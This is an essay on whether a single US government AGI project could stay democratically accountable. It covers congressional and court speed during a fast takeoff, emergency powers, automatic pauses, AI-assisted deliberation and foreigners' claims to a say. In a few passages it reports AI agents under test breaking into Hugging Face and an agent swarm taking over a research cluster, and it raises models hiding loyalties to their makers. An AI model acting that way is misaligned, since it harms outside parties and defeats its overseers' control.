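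Even so, 13 days is only about a ninth of a four-month takeoff, and 45 days is a little over a third, so Congress could act before the takeoff ended. It would have less chance to correct a mistake, because at the Patriot Act's speed it would have time to pass only two laws, and hardly any time to see how the first one worked.

The comparison also makes Congress look faster than it would be in a takeoff, because its response time is counted from the attack on the World Trade Center, which everyone knew about immediately. Anthropic's acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. If a project kept its progress secret, it could finish a four-month takeoff before Congress knew that one had begun.

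Speed also reduces the quality of legislation. Three days after the 2001 attacks, Congress passed a few lines authorising military force against those responsible, and presidents used that law for two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. But in the 13 days Congress spent on the 2008 bank rescue, it removed a clause from the Treasury's first draft that barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and arranged for the money to be released in stages. Legislators who know what safeguards they want can add them in under two weeks, but Congress had seen bank rescues before and would have no such experience of an AI takeoff.

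### How Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack

Congress faced a test in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

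On 9 September, 60 days after the attack began, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive that his subcommittee was investigating. Senator Richard Blumenthal also asked for information that day. The attack may not have been the only cause of this interest, because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a widely read warning that the laboratories would lose control of their systems. Some House Democrats wanted a select committee on AI if they won the midterms, and a Republican representative, Anna Paulina Luna, proposed a special session of Congress. But Hindustan Times noted that legislators had little time in session before the elections.

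The Democrats then won, so the new majority can start work in January 2027, almost six months after the attack. At twice the old pace, AI makes about a year of progress in that time. Anthropic alone finished training at least two unreleased models between August and October. Letters from two senators after two months are a weak response to what many people considered the clearest warning so far, though Congress might have moved faster after an attack that killed people, as it did in 2001.

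Congress still lacks basic facts. In November Wiblin complained that companies had not told the full story of how a swarm of AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. He wants Congress to ask staff under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR had to leave out. Neither step needs the president's signature, and both would let Congress start deliberating earlier next time, which may save more days than a faster vote.

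### Who should decide in an emergency?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that emergencies rightly shift power to the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that courts should defer to the executive, as they usually have, because it has better information than judges or legislators and can act quickly and in secret. Citing the responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, they later argued that the executive acts first and asks for broad powers, and that Congress grants most of them because it has no plan of its own. They don't think this makes a president a dictator, since a president still needs public support and has to face elections.

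Their argument is strongest when an emergency comes from outside and then passes. If terrorists attack, somebody has to decide within hours whether to close the airports, and Congress can reopen the question later. In a takeoff, Congress might not be able to reopen the question, because a president could release a system that no later government could withdraw. Elections would also do little to restrain her during a four-month takeoff that began a year after she took office. And a government with a monopoly would have caused much of the emergency itself. The president could order its laboratory to wait, so if she says there is no time to consult Congress, it may be because she has chosen not to slow down.

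She might answer that a foreign rival is forcing the project to move quickly. That would be a better reason for haste, but the officials who run the project would supply most of the evidence for it.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people can act both quickly and thoughtfully if they deliberate beforehand and turn the results into habits. For example, a bystander can start cardiopulmonary resuscitation as soon as a stranger collapses because doctors worked out the steps years earlier and the bystander has practised them. Scarry warns that leaders use emergencies to persuade citizens to stop thinking, and she objects to nuclear weapons largely because a president can launch them without anyone else's consent.

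People can practise resuscitation until it becomes a habit because one heart attack is much like another. There has never been an AI takeoff, so a legislature would have to practise for one without knowing its details. It could still decide some things in advance, such as who must agree before the project releases a system that nobody can withdraw. That rule would not depend on how the system worked.

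Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, would let presidents act first but make it steadily harder for them to continue. His 2004 paper *The Emergency Constitution* proposes that a president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend them for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A minority of legislators could therefore end an emergency that had become a pretext. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, under which parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60% after that.

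Under American law, a president can renew a national emergency every year without a vote in Congress, and Congress can end it only by passing a law. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

Ackerman designed his voting intervals with terrorism in mind, and they are too long for a fast takeoff. Suppose a president declares an emergency on the first day of a four-month takeoff. The legislature would vote after a week and again two months later, but the first vote that needed 70% would come just after the takeoff ended. If AI progressed at nine times the old pace, legislators would have to vote about once a week to have as much control per unit of progress as he intended. They might manage this for a few months on a narrow question. A more basic difficulty is that the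 systems the president had built under her emergency authority would still exist after that authority lapsed.

### When courts arrive too late

Courts can act faster than legislatures, because a single judge can issue a temporary order on the day someone sues. But the usual order, an injunction, tells someone to do or stop doing something from then on. It can forbid the army to use an AI system next week, but it can't reverse what has already happened, such as thousands of people copying a model.

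In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the US government to turn back aircraft taking Venezuelan deportees out of the country. Two were already in the air, and the government did not turn them back. Its lawyers later argued that the order did not apply outside American airspace. The men went to a prison in El Salvador. The Supreme Court cancelled the order because the men had sued in the wrong place, but by then they had been abroad for weeks. A few hours had made the difference, even though everyone involved was moving at human speed.

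Once an act is over, a court may dismiss a case about it as moot because a ruling would no longer change anything for the people who sued. American judges make an exception for acts that end too quickly for a full case and are likely to affect the same person again. A citizen who learned of one secret AI operation might use that exception to get a ruling about the next. She would still have to show that another was likely, and it would be too late to stop the first.

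Courts could do more if the law gave them advance warning. The government has to notify Congress 30 days before it completes a large arms sale to most countries. A similar rule for irreversible uses of AI would give opponents time to challenge them in court. But in 2019 the Trump administration skipped the wait for about $8 billion of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries by declaring an emergency. Congress has also never blocked a sale through this procedure, because the president can veto its objection. A waiting period for AI would be safer if a court or an independent body had to approve any exception.

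### Writing the rules before they are needed

Deciding in advance is probably the easiest remedy. Like Wiblin, Forethought suggests using the annual defence bill, in this case to set rules for government AI before a crisis. It also recommends having proposals ready when one comes, because politicians in a hurry tend to use plans that already exist. The Patriot Act is an example. Officials had wanted several of its surveillance powers for years, and Congress had refused some of them in the 1990s. After the September 11 attacks, those proposals were among the few that were ready.

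Wiblin argues that people who want stricter rules should draft them now, since another frightening incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He also expects the debate to get worse as it gets more urgent. Most of the legislators involved would know less about AI than the specialists do now, and some voters might simply want to punish the companies. He thinks campaigners will unite around a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Campaigners can win a vote with a slogan within 13 days, but someone must already have decided which systems the ban covers and who checks compliance.

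An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad emergency law. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire after about four years, then renewed most of them in 2006. Four years would be far too long during a takeoff, and Congress might prefer to let the powers expire when AI reached a certain level of capability, which somebody would have to measure.

### Pauses that need no vote

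An automatic pause would let Congress deliberate without first having to agree that there was an emergency. American stock exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, and until the next morning when it falls 20%. The pauses worked as planned four times in March 2020, and nobody had to persuade frightened traders to stop. An AI project could likewise be required to stop training when its systems reached a set level, and to start again only after Congress agreed. As with O'Keefe's proposed ban, the project would have to wait if Congress could not decide.

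Even the 60 to 90 day wait between models that Amodei proposed would give Congress enough time to pass a law, if it moved as fast as it did on the Patriot Act.

However, share prices are public, whereas AI progress is hard to measure. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI by that point. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the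 threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had.

Everyone in this dispute may have been honest, but a developer that must stop when it crosses a line has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. A government project would have the same reason. Independent measurement helps, but METR needed 11 weeks, and at nine times the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be almost two years of progress. A simpler trigger, such as a sudden increase in training compute, would be quicker to check but would probably have missed this acceleration, because training compute did not cause it. Congress may need several triggers, some of which would stop the project unnecessarily.

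Representative Ro Khanna has called for a "kill switch" for AI that behaves dangerously, and Trump has said he favours the idea. A switch might work well against a system that is attacking a company, but a takeoff could happen while every system behaved perfectly. Somebody also has to be willing to press the switch, and in a government project that person might be an official who reports to the president.

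### Slowing the project down

Slower development would make every other remedy easier. If the same three years of progress took 18 months instead of four months, AI would improve only twice as fast as before. During the 45 days it took to pass a law, AI would make what used to be three months of progress, instead of 13. The project would still reach the same systems, but legislators would have time to respond to more than one of them. Davidson told Transformer that the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". Wiblin would slow the race while models are around human level, so that developers can test the models and check their work.

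A government monopoly would have no domestic rival to race, but it could still refuse to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. A president who controlled the monopoly and agreed with Huang could end a slowdown alone.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing depends on what foreign rivals are doing. If it stopped for 45 days while Chinese developers continued at the old pace, it would lose 45 days. If a Chinese laboratory had started its own ninefold takeoff, the same pause would lose 13 months, more than the entire lead on Amodei's estimate. Slowing down early, before anyone is sure that a takeoff has begun, would therefore sacrifice much less of the lead. But a government that pauses early has to explain to voters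 why it is giving up benefits to avoid a danger that may not exist.

### AI that helps people deliberate

If AI can help researchers work faster, it may do the same for citizens and legislators. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the "Habermas Machine", a language model named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and fair discussion makes decisions legitimate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes their experiments, in which 5,734 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

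Participants worked in small groups and first wrote down their opinions privately. The model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the likely winner. Members then criticised this statement, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Groups ended up closer to agreement than they had started, and the results held up in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

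The 56% to 44% preference for the machine is modest, but its greater advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. However, the experiment left out much of what makes deliberation slow. Participants didn't question expert witnesses, read secret test results or argue with one another directly, and their mistakes had no consequences. A statement that most people can accept may also be vague, which would be a serious fault in a rule about when to stop a training run.

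Later projects have used AI to help with real decisions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county took part in a month-long online consultation about the area's future. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. No committee of volunteers could have read all of that in time. But local officials still had to decide what to do.

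In March 2024, 447 randomly chosen citizens in Taiwan met online for a day to consider how to stop fraudulent advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. AI helped to run and summarise their discussions. The citizens supported making the platforms responsible, and about four months later parliament passed a law on fraud with similar provisions, which is quick for a new kind of regulation. Most of those four months went on ordinary drafting and voting. AI could shorten the drafting too, by comparing versions of a bill overnight and answering legislators' questions about each clause, but members who oppose a bill will still find ways to delay it.

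Forethought wants legislators and judges to make much more use of AI to keep up with an automated government. It admits it has no great answers to how voters, legislatures and courts could work at machine speed while preserving democratic values. Perhaps they shouldn't try to work that fast. Legislators could use AI to read the project's logs and prepare their choices, but still make the few irreversible decisions slowly enough for people to change their minds.

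Legislators would also need AI they could trust. If the project kept the strongest models to itself, a committee might have to rely on the project's own AI for advice on whether the project should stop.

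## Does an electorate's consent give its government authority over foreigners?

Even if Congress had accurate information about the leading AI project, AI advisers it could trust and enough time to use them, its members would still answer only to American voters. About 340 million people live in the United States, roughly 4% of humanity, and a government with monopoly control of advanced AI would make decisions that change the lives of the other 96%.

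### What the rest of the world would depend on

The government could choose which countries used its best systems. It tried something similar with chips in January 2025, when the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and other rivals could buy almost none, and most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced limits. Poland, a member of NATO, protested. Poles had no vote on the rule or on the Trump administration's decision to drop it four months later.

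Allies' access to new models has depended on even looser arrangements. The British government's AI Security Institute began testing American models before their release in 2024, but only by agreement with the companies. The White House scheme of June 2026 offers early access to American federal agencies. Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos, so a foreign government that wanted to use it to check its power grid for flaws had to persuade the company. Under a monopoly, it would have to persuade the American government, and it could not turn to OpenAI if it were refused.

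Countries that did get access would soon rely on it. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after the two presidents quarrelled publicly. Ukraine's army had planned its defence around that intelligence and could not replace it at short notice. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on one American system would always be similarly vulnerable to a sudden cutoff.

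In the most extreme case, the project would end up governing other countries. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen after a fast takeoff. The first project to build superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The note calls these examples speculative. If they came true, Americans would be choosing a government for the whole world when they elected a president.

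### Who belongs in the electorate?

The problem arises even with smaller decisions. Suppose the project has built a system that spreads from computer to computer and repairs security flaws. The president wants to release it in the United States, but there is a 1% chance that it will escape and damage computers all over the world. The protection is worth $25 to each American, and the damage would cost each person on earth $1,000. The expected cost is therefore $10 a person, which leaves the average American with an expected gain of $15. A well-informed Congress might approve the release because Americans would gain about $5 billion in expectation, even though everyone else would lose about $79 billion.

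Whether foreigners should have a vote on the release is an example of what political theorists call the boundary problem. Democracy means rule by the people, but somebody has to decide who the people are. A vote can't settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought each society could draw the line wherever it liked. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, the political theorist Sarah Song (2012) repeats Robert Dahl's answer that this leads to absurdities. Dahl thought the American South was plainly undemocratic because it kept Black people from voting.

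The all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone whose interests the release affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends it by asking why citizens of one country vote together. They usually share a territory and a history, which he thinks matters mainly because it links their interests. But a law can also affect people it does not bind. A government that limits how many fish its own boats may catch changes how many are left for foreign boats in the same sea.

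Whom the president's decision affects depends on what she decides. Cancelling the release would affect hardly anyone abroad, while going ahead would put everyone abroad at risk. Nobody could therefore list the eligible voters until after the vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for this release means all of humanity. Somebody must also decide which questions to put to a vote, and almost any question might come up. So he concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

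Goodin accepts that this is impossible and suggests that international law could instead let people claim compensation for harm. Compensation would work for ordinary harms. But if the repair system escaped, the United States would owe foreigners about $7.9 trillion, more than the federal government spent in 2025, and if an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate.

Goodin's later essay *Proximity Principle, Adieu* explains that electorates based on territory once made sense because people dealt most often, and on the widest range of matters, with those who lived near them. He thinks distance now matters much less, because states can deeply affect people on other continents. He also suspects that voters resist sharing their power for the same reason that middle-class Britons did after winning the vote in 1832.

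The political theorist David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to vote on it. A job candidate has a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. She can demand only fair consideration. Miller accepts that affected people sometimes deserve a hearing, and occasionally a vote, but thinks governments can usually protect outsiders' interests by other means.

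His example works because the committee is supposed to be impartial. American voters would receive all of the benefit of the release and bear 4% of the risk, so they would be more like a candidate who appoints herself. Some philosophers would instead give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Song points out that this is radical, since Latin Americans might then have more say than US citizens over some American trade policies. If everyone had an equal stake in the release, Americans would have about 4% of the votes.

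### Does the government affect foreigners or rule them?

Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in any decision that binds or coerces them. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues for it from personal autonomy, meaning some control over one's own life. Coercion always threatens autonomy because it puts one person under another's will, even if she still has plenty of good options. A democratic government must therefore justify its coercion to the people it coerces by letting them take part in the decision, even if they would have agreed to it anyway.

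Abizadeh applies this to borders. A state's guards and immigration laws coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so he concludes that foreigners are entitled to take part in making border policy. He leaves open whether they should vote on it directly or have representatives. He also argues that democracy has no natural boundary, and that a state that closes its borders without consulting outsiders acts undemocratically.

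If the release goes wrong, it harms a Brazilian shopkeeper, but it does not give her orders, so the all-subjected principle alone would probably not entitle her to a vote. She would be entitled to one if the United States forbade Brazilians to develop advanced AI and sabotaged any laboratory that tried. It seems odd that a government would owe her a say when it threatened her, but not when it exposed her to a 1% chance of ruin. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) suggests treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would again imply a global electorate.

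Even the narrower principle may include a very large number of people. American law already criminalizes terrorism and drug trafficking by many foreigners abroad, and Goodin infers that those foreigners should have a say in that law. Miller replies that a threat hardly anyone has heard of does not shape people's lives the way their own government does. He thinks states should mostly stop making such laws and arrange with other governments to deal with cross-border crime.

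Miller argues more generally that a mismatch between voters and the people a decision reaches can be corrected in several ways. A country can let more people vote, limit where its decisions apply, or take some questions off the agenda. The United States could limit where its decisions apply by promising not to use its AI to police foreigners. But no promise can confine the repair system to American computers if it escapes. The government would then have to let foreigners share in the decision or give up the right to make it alone.

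### If democracy stops at the state

Other philosophers think the full demands of justice apply only within a state. Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of global justice* that people owe one another a fair distribution of wealth only when they live under the same coercive laws and can regard themselves as joint authors of those laws. They have humanitarian duties to everyone else, such as relieving extreme suffering and respecting basic rights. On this view, the United States should not expose foreigners to catastrophe for a small gain, but it need not give them a vote or an equal share of the project's profits. Critics call this view perverse because a state that ruled foreigners by force, without pretending to act in their name, might owe them less than it owes its own citizens.

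Song makes a more practical argument. Democracy needs political equality, which means protecting people's rights and giving them similar chances to influence decisions. It also needs enough solidarity that voters will listen to each other and sometimes give way. If everyone on earth voted on the release in June and a different group voted on a trade law in July, voters would have little reason to compromise in the hope that others would return the favour later. States also have courts and schools that help make citizens equal, and no world electorate has anything comparable.

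These are good reasons not to hold a global referendum on every AI model, but they don't give the United States authority over foreigners. If democratic authority stops at the border, American votes authorise the government to rule only people inside the country, so even if all 340 million Americans voted for the release, they would be accepting the risk only for themselves.

A defender of the release might answer that countries impose risks on each other all the time. The US Federal Reserve can cause a recession in Mexico by raising interest rates, and few people think Mexicans should vote on its decisions. But Mexico has its own central bank that can respond, and Mexican policies also affect Americans, which makes such risks easier to accept. Under a monopoly, one country would impose nearly all of the risks from advanced AI, and no other country could respond in kind.

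### Kind rulers and trustees

Suppose the president thinks about foreigners and cancels the release. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who revived the republican tradition in *Republicanism* (1997), would say that foreigners are still not free, because he thinks people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. In his view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could become cruel at any time, and the slave has to keep him happy.

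By this standard, a country that relied on the project would lack freedom even if it never lost access. Its ministers might avoid criticising the president in case she cut it off, even if she never threatened to. In a 2010 article on relations between peoples, Pettit looks to international bodies and to alliances of weaker states that can resist stronger ones. He does not conclude that everyone should vote in American elections. Countries that depend on American AI companies today have a similar problem, but they can at least switch companies. A single government project would end this competition, so it could make foreigners less free even if it treated them better.

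In *AJIL Symposium*, the law professor Eyal Benvenisti (2013) would leave decisions with states but make states trustees for humanity. A trustee manages something on behalf of others and must consider their interests. One of Benvenisti's reasons is that all people have equal moral worth, so a government must explain why it treats foreigners worse. Another is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that controls part of it owes others an explanation. In Benvenisti's view, a government may still put its own citizens first, but it must consider foreigners' interests, hear from them before deciding, and help them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss.

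The idea has gained some support in international law. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used the same phrase in its 2025 opinion on climate change when discussing duties to later generations. That opinion is advisory and concerned greenhouse gases.

Under Benvenisti's rules, the president would have to publish the risks of the release and hear objections from abroad. She would also have to add any free safeguard that protected foreigners, and might have to delay if the danger were catastrophic. But she would decide for herself whether she had listened. A court can remove an ordinary trustee who abuses the position, but no court could remove an American president on behalf of foreigners. Benvenisti acknowledges that colonial powers often claimed to act for humanity, but replies that his version only limits what powerful states may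 do and gives them no new right to intervene abroad.

### Having the right to decide

Foreigners could benefit from a project that had no right to rule them. Suppose the president shared the repair system with every country, and it was worth $25 to each person. Each would come out $15 ahead on average. Someone in Kenya might still prefer to avoid the 1% risk, and it is not obvious why an American president should make that choice for him.

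*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that work on AI governance focuses too much on results and too little on how people reach decisions, and that global AI governance needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate. Their later essay, *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone, but that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy.

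In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), Erman and Furendal distinguish a body's right to rule from people's belief that it has that right. An American project might become popular abroad by curing diseases without gaining a right to rule. Erman and Furendal also warn that concentrated control by powerful states and companies could entrench global inequalities, and they favour binding law over voluntary principles. A treaty could give foreigners a claim against the United States, which a presidential promise would not, but the treaty's strength would depend on the other parties' ability to enforce it.

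*Who Should Decide?* (2024) criticizes philosophers who argue about boundaries for treating democracy as an ultimate value. If democracy is valuable mainly because it protects people, then how an electorate would treat foreigners matters as much as whether it has the right to decide for them.

### Would American voters protect foreigners?

The best-known evidence, from Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), is discouraging. The two political scientists asked Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The ground invasion has stalled, and the president can either continue it, with about 20,000 more American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different groups read different versions of the story.

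About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing the invasion. Almost half still preferred the strike when it would kill two million, as Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports. If the president had already ordered the strike, just over 59% would approve, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The larger strike would kill 100 Iranians for each American soldier it saved.

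Another group of respondents could choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader remain only as a spiritual leader, but more than 40% preferred to kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan and Valentino concluded that respondents were doing more than weighing American lives against Iranian ones. They write in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president who considers using nuclear weapons in wartime.

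A commentary in War on the Rocks interprets the result as a desire for revenge and suggests that it might not extend to other countries. Iran was among the countries Americans liked least, and in the story it had attacked first. Most of the people at risk from the repair system live in countries that have done nothing to the United States. The survey therefore probably understates how much Americans would care about people in countries such as Canada.

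Survey answers also depend on the wording of the questions. In 2020 Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a version of the experiment in which the United States would bomb an Iranian city with conventional weapons. They added questions about law and ethics and found that most Americans strongly believed it was wrong to target civilians. They thought a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in a real war if the public debate included legal and moral objections, but a secret AI project would allow no such debate.

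The decision about the repair system may be easier for voters to get wrong than the one about the bomb. Respondents in the survey knew how many civilians would die, whereas voters who approved the release would be accepting a 1 in 100 chance of harm to people they never saw. They could support it without any hostility towards foreigners.

### What American law gives foreigners

American courts protect foreigners abroad much less than citizens. In 1990, after American agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect him there. In 2020 the court went further and stated that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US constitution.

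Surveillance law draws a similar line. To target an American for foreign intelligence, the government normally needs a judge to find probable cause that she is working for a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let the NSA target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The FISA court approved the general procedures once a year. In 2023 the government used this power against about 268,000 foreigners. An AI system could search far more of their messages than human analysts can.

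American presidents have sometimes offered foreigners more protection than the law required. After the Snowden leaks, Barack Obama ordered intelligence agencies to consider the privacy of people of all nationalities. In 2022 Joe Biden created a special court to review foreigners' complaints about surveillance, but only for people from countries the attorney general had approved, most of them in Europe. The US government had a commercial reason to satisfy Europe, because the European Union's highest court had twice struck down agreements that American companies relied on to move Europeans' data to the United States. People in countries with less bargaining power did not get the same right, and a later president can revoke Biden's order without Congress.

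People who want to restrain the US government's use of AI tend to start by protecting Americans. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and O'Keefe's examples for his proposed ban are all domestic. This is a sensible place to start, because a government that can spy on its opponents can also weaken the elections that restrain it. But a president could comply with both the restriction and the ban and still use AI to read the messages of everyone in Indonesia.

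### A coalition of democracies

Forethought suggests sharing the project among democratic governments, mainly because they could restrain one another. If the American president became an autocrat, her partners could oppose her use of the project. Forethought claims only that sharing is more attractive given the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government. Its note, which it presents as unfinished, does not weigh other considerations.

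Forethought would include only democracies, partly because it expects the United States to refuse to share control with everyone. It also argues that most of the gain from representing more people comes early. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten or 20. Comparing multiples may be a fair way to think about the variety of moral views in a government, but it is a poor way to think about the right to rule, because the second step adds more than seven billion people, each with as good a claim as any of the first 100 million.

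Each member of the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought worries that advanced AI could allow rapid population growth, including of digital citizens. If votes were allocated by population, the country that created new citizens fastest could take over. One vote for each country would not work either, because around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

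It would be hard to agree on the shares. Suppose the coalition consisted of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Together they have about 1.1 billion people, which leaves out roughly 87% of humanity. If they divided the votes by population, the United States would have about 31%. If India joined, it would have about 57% and the United States about 13%. The United States would refuse those terms, so the shares would have to reflect power or money more than population.

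Philosophers who accept the all-affected principle disagree about whether it permits unequal votes. Angell and Huseby discuss two proposals in *The All Affected Principle*. One would weight each person's vote by how much a decision affects her, and the other would give everybody the same total voting power to spread across many decisions. Fixed national shares would follow neither proposal, and Forethought admits that they could become very unfair as populations changed.

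This is one reason Forethought wants the arrangement to expire after a set number of years, so that members have to negotiate a new one. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40%. But the Americans needed partners, because a telephone network is of little use unless other countries connect to it. A government that had built superintelligence in the interim might not need them, which would weaken Ikenberry's case for self-restraint.

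America's partners would have the most leverage before the project began. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that chip factories need, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Forethought points out that other countries could threaten to withhold such supplies to get access to a project's models. They would do better to demand voting rights while the project still needed their supplies.

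### A voice without a vote

Countries outside the coalition would get what Forethought calls major benefits, and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty later. Offering these would serve the coalition's own interest, because a government that feared losing its independence might steal the model weights, take risks with safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. But a country that is about to become far stronger would find it hard to make such assurances credible. Britain, for example, had a written right of consent over American use of the atomic bomb and lost it within five years.

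Consultation would require less of the United States. Song discusses Miller's suggestion that people whom a foreign government may coerce could send representatives to speak before its legislature. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes multilateral review of major decisions. Leading developers would remain responsible for assessing the risks of their models, and the people affected would have rights of supervision.

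At a hearing on the repair system, foreign representatives could point out that their people stood to lose $79 billion. Congress might otherwise miss this loss, since a cost-benefit study that counted only Americans would show a net gain. The representatives might also persuade Congress to share the system's benefits abroad. But if Congress voted for the release anyway, they could do nothing more. Song thinks a hearing falls short of the all-subjected principle, because people under coercion should at least have an equal say in what kind of participation they get.

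### Slower decisions and autocratic partners

Sharing control among more countries would take time. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, even though the EU's members already shared a parliament and a court. If AI were progressing at nine times its old pace, a coalition that argued for two months would fall behind by as much progress as used to take a year and a half, so a president facing a rival could reasonably refuse to wait.

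The delay would matter less if the partners voted on only a few questions. The project's managers could run experiments and sell services without asking anyone abroad. They would need foreign consent to release something that nobody could withdraw, such as the repair system, or to use AI to disarm another country. A government should make such decisions slowly anyway.

Autocracies pose a harder problem. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in them. If governments voted in a world body, most people would be represented by a government they could not remove, as people in China would be. Forethought adds that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.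 It fears that a global democracy might therefore choose to become less democratic.

But leaving autocracies out would not protect their citizens, who would face the same 1% risk as everyone else and have even fewer ways to object. An autocrat does not want the repair system to destroy his country's computers either, so he may represent his people fairly well on this question. A treaty could let all governments object to a release that endangered the whole world, without letting autocracies help run the project or see how its models work. Autocracies might object to every release in order to catch up, so the treaty would need independent experts to judge whether the danger was real.

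*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that most states take no direct part in international discussions of AI, and suggests that the strongest argument for including more of them is that rules on AI, much like rules on pandemics, have to be global to work. If China had no say over American AI releases, it would have little reason to consult anyone about its own, and Americans would bear the risk of those releases without a vote.

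## Can a single government project be designed to stay accountable?

Congress could try to fix many of these weaknesses through the law that creates the project. It could require inspections, votes and reports, and even hearings for foreigners. But the project's leaders would have to keep obeying that law after they had the strongest AI in the world, and merging the companies would remove some of the people best placed to notice if the leaders stopped.

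Davidson and Hadshar compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They define a single project as one body doing all the large-scale training, because the government has either merged the companies or shut down all but one. Under their definition, five companies would still be five projects even if a regulator licensed every training run.

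### One project or several

Rival companies can monitor each other. If Anthropic hid a loyalty to its own executives in its models, OpenAI would have the skill to find it and a commercial reason to make it public. After a merger, the people with that skill would work for the same employer. Rivals also sell their best models because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. Because a president's time is limited, she could follow one project much more closely than six, so the project and the executive would probably become closely tied.

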